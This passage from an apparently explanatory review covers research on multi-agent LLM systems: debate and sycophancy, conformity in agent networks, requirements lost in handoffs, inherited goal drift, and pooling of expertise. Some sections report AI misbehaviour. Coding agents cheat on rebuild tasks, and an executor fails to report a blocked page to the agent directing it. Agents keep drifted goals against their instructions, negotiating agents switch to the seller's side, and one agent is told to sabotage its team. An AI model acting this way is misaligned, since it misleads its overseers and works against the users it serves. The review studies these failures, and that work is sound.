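Pairs gained almost nothing from debate unless they had a judge. Yao and colleagues conclude that larger groups are more resilient to sycophancy, but a simpler explanation is that a trio can settle a disagreement by majority vote and a pair cannot. For three of the four trios, the judge raised both accuracy and the collapse rate, so a higher collapse rate does not always mean worse answers. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, pairs without a judge did worse than a single agent and collapsed on 80% to 86% of their disagreements, while trios scored about the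 same as a single agent. The researchers did not report what the trios would have scored by voting before the debate, so it is impossible to tell how much of the trios' gain on MMLU-Pro came from discussion.

To connect collapse with sycophancy, the researchers calculated how often an agent abandoned a correct position during a disagreement. They also had GPT-5 mini rate from 0 to 100 how far the agent was echoing others. Across the CommonsenseQA groups, the two measures had a correlation of 0.90. This evidence is weakened by an overlap between the measures. The researchers instructed GPT-5 mini to look for agents that changed their responses to match others, and an agent that drops a right answer for a peer's wrong one fits that description almost by definition.

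Changing the agents' attitudes is a more direct test. Yao and colleagues wrote eight prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that thinks independently to a "peacemaker" that values harmony above accuracy. Two Qwen agents did worst on CommonsenseQA when both were peacemakers, but their accuracy varied only from 82.0% to 83.9% across combinations. A Qwen and Llama pair ranged from 79.0% to 82.1% and did best when both were troublemakers, though Qwen alone scored 85.5%. The largest gap between attitudes was 5.9 points, for a mixed pair on MMLU-Pro. That gap probably overstates the effect, because it compares the best and worst of 81 combinations. Changing the judge's attitude made little difference.

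Agents can also sound agreeable without changing their minds. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* had groups of two or three recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8 27B, debate 50 questions about political and social issues. Agents said they strongly agreed with a peer in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly, and in 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Yet their final choice matched their initial one in 92% to 97% of comparisons. These questions had no right answer, and some agents presumably agreed from the start. Still, the result is a reason not to treat polite language as evidence of sycophancy, or critical language as evidence that a group is reconsidering.

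### Strong and weak agents together

A capable agent might improve a group by explaining its reasoning to weaker agents. Wynn and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. Groups of three answered questions, debated for two rounds and then voted. The table shows the accuracy of votes taken before and after the debate.

| Group | Everyday knowledge | Academic subjects | School math |
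|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT, one Llama | 74.8% → 74.0% | 82.6% → 81.0% | 93.6% → 94.6% |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
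| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |

Debate lowered accuracy on everyday knowledge in every group, including the three groups of identical agents that the table omits. Many of the drops are within the margin of error, but a drop in every group is harder to dismiss as chance. On school math, where agents can check one another's work, six of the ten groups improved.

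A debate can improve a group's answer and still leave the user worse off than with the best agent alone. The group with one of each model gained 5.6 points on academic subjects and reached 63.4%, but GPT-4o mini alone scored 82.6%. Where one model is clearly stronger, adding weaker ones lowers accuracy by more than discussion raises it.

Wynn and colleagues found that agents changed their answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, but the study had no control in which agents reconsidered alone. Telling agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer did not reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases increased them. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* found more corrections than harmful changes in every case. Teams of different small models overturned 63.7% of their initial wrong majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical ones. Most of the corrections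 came in the first exchange, which fits the evidence from Becker and colleagues that later rounds do little good.

### Who reads whom

In most of these debates every agent reads every other. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, varied that arrangement. Seven agents judged whether each of 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes was true or false, and stated their confidence. In a ring, each agent read two neighbors, while in a complete network it read all six others. A fixed formula then combined the agent's verdict with its neighbors'. If α is the weight an agent gives itself, the support for "false" is

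s = [αp + (1 − α)F] / [αp + (1 − α)(F + T)]

for an agent that itself says "false" with confidence p, where F and T are its neighbors' total confidence in "false" and "true". The agent keeps its verdict if s is at least 0.5.

Suppose an agent has confidence 0.8 and a self-weight of 0.75, and all its neighbors say "true" with confidence 0.6. With two neighbors, as in a ring, s is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or 0.67, and the agent keeps its answer. With six, as in a complete network of seven agents, s is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9), or 0.40, and it switches.

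Denser networks nevertheless did better on average. With a self-weight of 0.75, which usually gave the best results, seven GPT-4o agents reached 79% accuracy in a ring and 85% in a complete network. The complete network also reached agreement sooner, after 3.4 rounds instead of 5.1. A single GPT-4o scored 70%. The other two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, showed the same pattern with smaller gains. Han and colleagues did not report a simple vote of seven independent answers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from interaction. They say only that standard errors were below nine points, so differences of three to six points are uncertain.

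In a star network, six agents report to a central agent, which decides alone after a single round. The central agent's quality mattered more than that of the other six. With GPT-4o at the center and GPT-3.5 making up one side of the network, accuracy was 82%. When the researchers swapped the two models, accuracy fell to 77%. The GPT-3.5 center agreed with other GPT-3.5 agents 81% of the time but with the stronger GPT-4o agents only 69% of the time, which may have limited how much the stronger agents could help.

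Dense networks also produced more wrong verdicts held with high confidence. In one case, seven agents judged the claim that spiders run toward people for protection when they sense danger. Four correctly called it false at first, with confidence between 0.59 and 0.63. After three rounds all seven called it true, with confidence between 0.71 and 0.80, and one gave the reason "Network agreement justifies the conclusion."

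Han and colleagues attribute this to strong pressure to conform, but something else seems to have been involved. The right answer started with more agents and more confidence, so the formula would have kept all four correct agents on it at the first update, whatever their self-weight. The shift must have come from the agents themselves, which read their neighbors' reasons and gave a new verdict in each round. A minority had suggested that spiders might run to the nearest cover, which could happen to be a person, and this was plausible enough to win over the majority. A group of agents planning an outing could be just as vulnerable to a plausible remark that a famous castle must surely have a ramp.

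### One agent with the same budget

Debates use a lot of text, and a single agent might do as well if it could think for as long. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* set the same cap on reasoning tokens for both and tested them on questions that require linking several facts. In its version of debate, two agents answered and criticized each other before another model wrote the final answer. These are the average accuracies over two datasets and four models, including Qwen3 30B and Gemini 2.5 Pro:

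| Cap on reasoning tokens | One agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

A cap of 100 tokens was too small for either the single agent or the multi-agent systems to reason usefully. From 500 tokens upward, the single agent scored higher, but by less than a point at the largest caps. It also usually used fewer tokens than the multi-agent systems, which it could do because the cap was only a maximum. The debaters could not see each other's reasoning, which may also have put debate at a disadvantage.

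The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still did better with debate, scoring 3 to 5 points higher on the harder dataset at every cap from 500 tokens up. A single Gemini agent tended to stop thinking well before it reached its cap, so debate may have scored higher because its agents thought more. When the researchers prompted the single agent to consider different interpretations before answering, debate's lead shrank at each of those caps and disappeared at 2,000 tokens.

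The paper offers a theoretical reason to expect single agents to win. If agents pass on messages made from the full context, those messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the context did, so an ideal reader of the context does at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. Real models are not ideal readers, however, and when the researchers replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, a chain of agents working step by step beat a single agent. The argument also applies better to such a chain than to debate, where every agent can still read the original question.

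*Think More or Read More?* (2026) makes a similar argument about debate and voting, based on space. Suppose each of n agents can use W tokens, of which the question and other fixed text take up F. If each peer's message is m tokens long, an agent in a debate has

W − F − (n − 1)m

tokens left for its own reasoning, while an agent that only votes has W − F. With 8,000 tokens, 500 of fixed text and four peers who each write 1,000, a debater has 3,500 tokens left and a voter has 7,500. If more room for reasoning never hurts, voting is at least as good as debate. The exception is when peers' messages contain something that raises the best accuracy an agent could reach however long it thought. A note about the castle's stairs might do that for an agent that did not know about them. Extra room also matters less once an agent has enough of it, which fits the small gap between one agent and debate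 at caps of 5,000 tokens and above.

A single agent seems to do better partly because it stays close to the question. On the harder dataset, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, a single agent was right and a step-by-step chain wrong on 124 questions, and the reverse was true on 72. The chain's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other entities. This helped when the single agent had missed the answer, but it also led the chain away from what the question required. In 23 of the 124 cases, the right answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but not in its final answer.

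A vote over repeated answers is even harder for debate to beat. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, three agents debating for three rounds beat a single answer by 3.3 points on school math, 6.6 on academic subjects and 5.7 on everyday knowledge. Against a vote over nine answers from the same model, debate had no advantage on the first two and lost by 2.3 points on everyday knowledge. The debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, mostly because agents had to reread one another's messages.

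*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate did only slightly better than voting overall, because its gains on many questions were largely canceled out by losses on others. A system would do better if it could tell in advance which questions to debate. The researchers tried to predict this from three initial votes, and could identify questions on which debate was unlikely to hurt, but not those on which it would help.

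## Tests of whether instructions survive handoffs between agents

Agents in a debate can usually reread the user's question, but an agent that receives a handoff may have only a summary of it. Researchers can test what a summary loses by choosing a requirement in advance, confirming that an earlier agent understood it, and checking whether the next agent still follows it. Such tests measure directly whether a requirement survives the handoff, unlike tests with answer keys.

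Sun and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind, using invented office tasks such as exporting customer data or sharing a restricted document. In each task, a reviewing agent read the full rules and correctly identified a reason to stop. A model then wrote a handoff note. A third agent, the executor, saw the note but not the full rules and chose an action from a short list.

### What makes a requirement binding

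Sun and colleagues describe a requirement with four fields. For the earlier example of a document that lacks security approval, they are:

- **Stop status:** nobody may send the document yet.
- **Prerequisite:** the document needs security approval.
- **Responsible person or team:** the security reviewers can grant it.
- **Fallback:** the agent may request approval in the meantime.

A note that reads "security approval is still outstanding" mentions the prerequisite, but an executor could take it as a reminder for later. The instruction "Do not send this until security approves it; request approval now" is much harder to misread that way.

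The researchers counted a requirement as weakened if the note presented it as a caveat, postponed it, or left out information needed to act on it. This broad category includes notes that reverse the requirement and notes that lose only part of it.

### How notes weaken requirements

The main experiment had 1,296 runs with six model configurations, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table shows some of the ways the models wrote the notes.

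| How the note treated the requirement | Requirement weakened | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on the full description | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed it repeatedly | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Deferred responsibility for it | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cited a precedent | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Compressed it but kept its structure | 27.8% | 0% |

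Repeated compression weakened the most requirements, but deferring responsibility led to forbidden actions almost twice as often. A likely reason is that compression mostly drops details. A note without the approver's name can still make the executor cautious, but a note that leaves approval for someone to sort out later gives the executor a reason to go ahead. The comparison is rough because deferral involved a single note and compression a chain of them.

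That chain was also simulated in a single model response, which described all the stages and then produced the final note, so no message passed through several agents. Sun and colleagues did repeat five of the conditions in AutoGen and LangGraph, two common frameworks for building multi-agent systems, and found a similar pattern, but they ran each condition only eight times in each framework.

These percentages do not measure how often requirements weaken in practice. The researchers designed each condition to push the note in a particular direction, and the tasks were synthetic, with fixed permissions and a few possible actions. They also told the executor to treat the note as authoritative and not to stop for a mere caveat. An executor following those instructions would go ahead once a note had turned a requirement into a caveat, so the rates of forbidden action partly reflect the instructions.

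In a separate comparison that included milder conditions, a light summary weakened 25.0% of requirements and led to no forbidden actions. An ordinary handoff with two simulated steps weakened every requirement, and the executor chose a forbidden action 54.2% of the time. The two procedures also used different formats, so the extra step may not be the only cause of the difference.

The results varied greatly by model. Across all conditions in the main experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning chose a forbidden action 58.3% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini never did, although 22.7% of requirements were still weakened in its runs. To check the scoring, five other models judged 240 notes without knowing how the notes were produced. Their majority judgment matched the original scoring on 93% of the clear cases for whether a requirement was still binding, but on only 65% for whether the responsible person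 was still identified.

### Agents told to preserve everything

A message can pass through several agents without being damaged. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) gave models short work briefs containing 12 facts, such as who owned a task, when it was due and what was prohibited. Each agent saw only the previous agent's message and had to reissue the complete brief. After six handoffs, a grader used the final message to answer a question about each fact.

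With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the relay, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every format. Asking the agents to analyze the brief before passing it on made messages 24% to 53% longer but had little effect on accuracy. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, a far smaller model, 61.2% to 81.7% of the facts survived.

The format mattered much more for the small model. When Zeng told it to write ordinary prose but keep every name and number exact, 96.2% of the facts survived the first handoff and 81.7% survived the sixth. When it had to use JSON, a structured data format, with six fixed fields, 80.0% survived the first handoff and about 75% survived the sixth. It lost more facts with JSON at first but fewer later, because converting a brief into fixed fields was harder for it than copying existing fields.

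Careful copying also preserves mistakes. Partway through the small model's relays, Zeng replaced the name of a task's owner with a wrong one. Three handoffs later, the wrong name remained in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. The agents could not recover the right name because they saw only the altered message. If a planner wrote "accessible venue preferred", later agents would copy that just as faithfully.

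Zeng's results are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues because the agents had different jobs. Zeng told every agent to preserve everything, while most systems ask agents to shorten, interpret or act on what they receive. Zeng says this difference explains the much larger losses in some other studies, including one by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. The relay test also measured whether a reader could still find each fact, not whether an agent would obey a prohibition it found.

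An agent can also fail to report important information to the agent that assigned the work. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search systems, an executor agent could not open a web page because the site blocked automated visitors. It did not report this to the agent directing the search, which kept making requests that ran into the same obstacle.

### One agent summarizing for itself

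A single agent can lose requirements in much the same way. When a long task fills the space a model has for text, the system often asks the model to summarize its work, discards the full record and continues from the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with recent models on programming tasks. The agents had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: they could not copy it, access the internet or derive their implementation from the original.

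On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the instructions for summarizing explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. A rule missing from one summary could rarely return in a later one, because the agent wrote each new summary from the last. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

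Agents in these runs began cheating before the first summary, so the lost rules do not explain why they cheated. Test scores can fail to reflect the loss of these rules. On these programming tasks, summarizing earlier and more often had little effect on how well the finished program worked, because the agent could reread the program in its own files. The rules about how to write the program were not in those files.

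Salle and colleagues found the same imbalance in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the users' feature requests, but 35.9% of their instructions about how to work and 36.8% of their instructions about what to leave alone. For the Saturday outing, this suggests "find a museum" would be more likely to survive than "don't book anything until I've checked the entrance".

Adding agents can still cause more instructions to be lost, because dividing the work creates handoffs. *Signed but Not Safe* describes a test by Li and Wang (2026) based on rules for financial decisions. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the rate at which policy facts weakened rose from 0% when one agent did all the work to 85% when it delegated to others.

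### Restoring the requirement

Sun and colleagues tested whether damaged notes cause forbidden actions by restoring all four fields in the 64 mostly defective notes described earlier. The share of executors that recognized the requirement as a reason to stop rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero.

In a related test with newly written notes, they restored one field at a time:

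| What they restored | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2% |
| Prerequisite only | 73.4% |
| Responsible person only | 21.9% |
| Fallback only | 10.9% |
| Stop status only | 0% |
| All four fields | 0% |

Restoring the prerequisite made little difference, even though the executor could then see exactly which approval was missing. This is good evidence that mentioning a condition is not enough to make an executor follow it. But besides changing the description, the repairs updated the note's status labels, and restoring the fallback also replaced the recommended action with a safe one. The executor may sometimes have just followed the new recommendation.

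The other remedy is the authorization check described earlier, which changes what the executor does. Three stricter versions of it, including one that supplied the result of a simulated permission lookup, cut forbidden actions to zero. All of these checks leave the note defective, so a system that reuses its notes needs the repair as well.

Sun and colleagues could make perfect repairs because they had written the requirements themselves. A working system has to extract them from the user's message. *Signed but Not Safe* tested this on 48 synthetic tasks with Qwen3 8B. One agent read the request and wrote a handoff, two others proposed settings, and a fourth combined them. In the more elaborate versions, a check could reject the result, and the system made no decision if a second attempt also failed. These are the results without any attacker:

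| Form of the handoff | Met every requirement | Broke a requirement | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Structured list | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Structured list, checked by a model | 35.4% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
| Quotes and rules, checked by a program | 47.9% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| Perfect list, checked by a program | 60.4% | 0% | 39.6% |

Structure alone helped only a little, although it protected against further summarizing. When another agent shortened the handoff to 120 words, violations rose to 75.0% with ordinary text and stayed at 56.2% with a structured list. The program's checks prevented most violations, but mainly by refusing to act. Refusing is better than making a booking the user's father can't use, but it leaves the outing unbooked.

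Even with a perfect list and a second attempt, the system found no acceptable decision for 39.6% of the tasks. Many of the violations in the other rows may therefore have occurred because the model struggled to solve the task, rather than because a requirement was lost in a handoff. The 14.6% that passed the program's check suggest a different problem, an incomplete list. The agent that wrote the list captured the most important requirement in only 80.9% of cases, and the program cannot enforce a rule that the list omits.

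Checked lists did not help every model. With gpt-oss-20b, systems using a plain structured list broke a requirement in 2.8% of cases, compared with 11.1% for those using a digitally signed checked list. Systems using an unsigned checked list met every requirement 33.3 percentage points less often than those using the plain one. Translating a request into formal rules gives a model another chance to make a mistake, and if the model already handles plain lists well, the added mistakes can outweigh the protection. A simpler precaution is to show every agent the original request. *Signed but Not Safe* reports that this reduced unauthorized actions in Xu and colleagues' MasDrift study.

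### Taking over another agent's work

A system could avoid lossy summaries by giving the next agent the whole record. But Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that a complete record can also lead an agent away from its goal. They used a simulated investment fund in which an agent had to maximize profits while news articles and messages urged it to care about carbon emissions. They measured drift as

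0.5 − 0.5 × (R − W)/T

where R is the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal, W is the money in stocks that do not, and T is the total budget. With $7 million of a $10 million budget in the right stocks and $3 million in the wrong ones, drift is 0.3. If all the money is invested, drift is simply the share in the wrong stocks.

When each model worked alone for 30 steps, drift stayed at or near zero for all except the older GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then had the other models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Although the instruction to maximize profits was still in place and the record was complete, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued in GPT-4o-mini's direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning generally identified the right goal but did not fully act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

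In a harder version, the fund's objective changed from cutting emissions to making a profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the first phase and the start of the second, and only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift after taking over. Most of the others invested new money for profit but did not sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited. One Qwen agent correctly noted that profit was now the only objective, then kept weak stocks because it had no explicit order to sell them. This is closer to failing to undo earlier work than to forgetting the goal, but the user still gets a portfolio that does not do what they asked.

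Some models also follow their own earlier record, not just a weaker model's, over their instructions. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote their original instructions to favor low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude with reasoning and the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal.

The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agents' assigned goal was to put insured patients first, so drift meant giving priority to the sickest. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure. The investment test with outside pressure used a single GPT-4o-mini record, so it shows that inherited drift can happen, but not how common it is. All the models also predate those of late 2026.

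### Agents that switch sides

An agent can also lose its user's objective while talking to an agent that represents someone else. In *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), customer agents negotiated with seller agents over hotel rooms, cars and business supplies, and sometimes began to talk like the seller. In one conversation, an agent booking a hotel room proposed a package as though it worked for the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted.

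The rate of such role changes ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash had rates of 64% to 73% across the three kinds of negotiation, while GPT-5 stayed between 2% and 10%. The average rate was 32.8% for models that used reasoning and 37.7% for those that did not. Even telling agents that they represented only the customer's interests did not eliminate them.

About 93% of conversations ended in a completed transaction, and the researchers looked for role changes only among those. A system that measured success by bookings would therefore have counted every conversation with a role change as a success. The changes began after an average of 7.6 turns, so a short test could miss many of them. A GPT-4o judge identified the changes and agreed with human reviewers 91.1% of the time on a sample of 150 conversations. It counted changes in language as well as in decisions,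 so some cases may not have left the customer with a worse deal.

Making each agent state its role in every reply was the most effective remedy and lowered the rate to about 9%. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested this only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models, so comparing the 9% with the overall averages, which include Gemini 2.5 Flash, exaggerates the improvement.

### When the user's wishes change

Remembering everything the user said can cause errors if the user has changed their mind. For example, a user might ask for an outing with lunch on Saturday, move it to Sunday, and later drop the lunch. An agent that then books lunch on Saturday has followed the original request instead of the current one.

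In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how well single agents handle changes to a user's request. They turned 627 tasks in areas such as coding, mathematics and summarizing into conversations in which a simulated user revised or withdrew parts of the request. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a mean score of 0.476 when there were few changes and 0.384 when there were many. Each agent worked alone, so the drop cannot be explained by having many agents.

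The conversations with more changes were also longer, averaging 37.1 turns compared with 13.2. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran a control on 125 tasks in which the user gave the final request at the start and then repeatedly confirmed that nothing had changed. Length alone accounted for little of the decline. The mean score in the control was 0.734, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for equally long conversations with changes.

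Current models have the same difficulty. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, got full marks on 58% to 64% of the tasks when they received the final request directly, but only 18% to 26% after conversations in which the request changed many times. These scores measure success on the whole task, so they also reflect errors other than following an outdated request.

Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this by having a model keep a separate list of the user's current requirements and remove anything the user had replaced or withdrawn. With Qwen3.5-122B and a moderate number of changes, the list raised the mean score from 0.367 to 0.467. Two existing methods of compressing the conversation scored 0.354 and 0.392, possibly because a summary can preserve both "Saturday" and "Sunday" without showing which still applies. The list itself may not account for all of the gain, since simpler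 recaps with the same computing budget did not perform measurably worse.

Giving the agent a perfect list of current requirements raised the score to 0.549, well below the 0.778 it scored when it saw only the final request. The agent with the list could also see the whole outdated conversation, which seems to have kept interfering. A handoff might therefore help if the new agent received an accurate statement of what the user now wants and none of the discarded versions. The difficulty is producing that statement, because an agent that cannot see the original conversation cannot notice what the statement left out.

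## Experiments on merging expertise, scattered facts and full solutions

A handoff can lose a requirement because the next agent never sees it. Merging can lose one even when an agent states it plainly, because the group or synthesizer decides how much weight to give each contribution. Researchers have tested this with groups in which one agent knows more than the rest, each agent knows something different, or every agent drafts a full solution. Most of these experiments score the final answer against an answer key, a scoring program or a judge's preference, and only a few check whether a required condition survived.

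### When one agent knows more than the others

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) used three tasks that psychologists designed for human teams. In the first, the team ranks 15 items by how much they would help astronauts survive after crash-landing on the Moon. The team's error is the total number of places by which its items differ from their positions in NASA's ranking. The second task is a similar ranking after a yacht fire, and in the third the team ranks candidates for student president.

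Each team had four agents, all built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, all on GPT-4o-mini, or two on each. They discussed the task for four rounds and then voted. In the main version, only one agent, the expert, had the information behind the correct ranking. The table shows average errors, so lower is better.

| Task | Expert alone | Team with one expert | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 15.0 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
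| Yacht fire | 21.4 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Even when teams with one expert knew which agent it was and were instructed to start from its ranking and avoid compromise, they did much worse than the expert alone. Teams that didn't know which agent was the expert did about as badly on the two survival tasks. Four experts together did roughly as well as one, so discussion alone does not explain the loss.

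The voting rule may explain some of it. The expert had one vote in four, and the system broke ties at random. If agents voted on whole rankings and all four rankings differed, the system would choose a non-expert's ranking three times out of four. A team of four experts would not have this problem, because any of its rankings would be well informed.

Pappu and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the conversations. In one, a non-expert wanted to move a portable heater up to seventh place. The expert refused, because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon in spacesuits that regulate temperature. Another non-expert then proposed eighth place as a compromise. Gemini 3.0 Pro classified such behavior in 30 conversations per task, and the researchers compared how often it occurred with how far the team's error exceeded the expert's.

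| Behavior | Correlation with the gap, Moon landing | Correlation with the gap, student president |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts defer to the expert | −0.44 | −0.68 |
| Non-experts propose a middle position | +0.55 | +0.69 |
| Expert accommodates the others | +0.58 | +0.61 |

Teams that compromised more did worse, and teams that deferred more did better. The yacht task showed the same pattern, but too weakly to rule out chance.

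These correlations do not prove that compromise caused the errors. An expert that explains itself badly might lead the team both to compromise and to rank poorly. The conversations also came from teams built on different models, and a model that compromises more may be worse at ranking for other reasons. Part of the correlation comes from how the gap is defined, since a team that copies the expert's ranking exactly has a gap of zero.

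Changing the agents' instructions is a better test of cause. On the Moon task, an automated prompt search produced a prompt that told agents to copy the expert exactly, which reduced the error from 23.2 to 16.8. The expert working alone had an error of 13.6. Deference seems to help when the team knows who the expert is, but the other members are unnecessary if all they do is copy the expert.

The gap also widened as teams grew from two agents to four and then eight. Each team still had only one expert, whose share of the votes fell from a half to an eighth, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of team size itself. Diluting one agent's influence can also help. When the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's result barely changed.

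The results were more favorable to teams on standard benchmarks, where the teams combined stronger and weaker models such as GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Each test had 100 questions.

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team discussion | Team told whom to trust | Best single member | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 73.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
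| Isolated facts (SimpleQA) | 44.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 61.0% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

The maximum loss of 41.1% reported in the paper's abstract compares the ordinary team's 28.0% on Humanity's Last Exam with the 47.5% of questions that at least one member got right. Relative to the best single member, the loss is only 3.4%. Discussion also beat an immediate vote on all five benchmarks, so the weaker models in these mixed teams must have used information from the stronger ones. The only large loss relative to the best member was in mathematics, where two of the four models scored below 40% alone.

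Teams that were told which agent to trust beat their best member on four of the five benchmarks. But the researchers used the answer key to choose that agent for each question, which a working system could not do. On Humanity's Last Exam, the team still scored 11.5 points less than it would have by always copying the named agent.

In the outing example, the expert is whichever agent knows about the castle's stairs. Agents can reasonably compromise on how long to spend at the museum, but shortening the castle visit to half an hour would still require climbing the stairs.

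### When each agent knows part of the answer

Sometimes no agent is the expert, because each one has a different piece of the evidence. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts that everyone has favor a wrong option, but the facts that each member holds alone reveal the right one when combined. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark built from 65 such tasks.

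In one task, four agents must choose a place of refuge. All of them know that West City has well-supplied hotels and lies across a bridge, and that East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies through a tunnel. They also know that North Hill has only a school with little privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. Each agent has one further fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
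- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by its driveway. The agent that knows about the truck has no reason to think it matters until another agent mentions the fire.

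The researchers compared agents' answers when they worked alone with only their own facts, after a discussion, and when they worked alone with all the facts. On three tasks, people were right 12.5% of the time before discussion, 38.5% after it and 60.4% with all the facts. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 0.8%, 23.3% and 73.3%.

Across all 65 tasks and 15 models, agents' answers were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% when a single agent had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% with all the facts. GPT-5 Nano did not improve. These figures do not show how often groups fail in ordinary use, because GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks and the researchers kept a task from it only if GPT-4.1 usually succeeded with all the facts and usually failed without them.

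Further tests showed that the agents struggled mainly to share facts, not to reason about them. On a subset of 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% in ordinary discussion to 92.6% when every agent had to reveal everything in the first round. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 17.3% to 98.2%. Asking agents to share everything worked less well than requiring it. On the three original tasks, asking raised GPT-4.1's accuracy only to 46.7%. Longer discussions did not reliably help.

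A simple procedure also worked well. In each of two rounds, every agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarized the evidence and voted. Accuracy on the 18 tasks reached 80.0% with GPT-4.1, 72.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 74.3% with the smaller Flash-Lite.

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the baselines on the 18 tasks are strangely low. In ordinary discussion, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17.3% on these tasks but 55.0% on the full benchmark, even though 15 of the 18 were randomly sampled. Flash-Lite scored 4.3% and 39.4%. Measured against the full-benchmark scores, the procedure's gain is about 18 points instead of 55 for Flash, and about 35 instead of 70 for Flash-Lite.

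Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, replaced the fixed procedure with a controller that decides what should happen next. After each message, the agents state how likely they think each option is. The controller uses these beliefs, along with estimates of how much new evidence has appeared and how repetitive the discussion has become, to choose among four moves:

- **Challenge:** ask an agent to look for evidence against the leading answer.
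- **Clarify:** ask an agent to explain why it disagrees.
- **Seek evidence:** ask for a fact that no one has shared.
- **Route:** ask an agent that has said little for its most useful facts.

For the first two moves, the system picks the agent that disagrees most with the group. For the other two, it picks the agent that has spoken least, since that agent is most likely to have something left to share.

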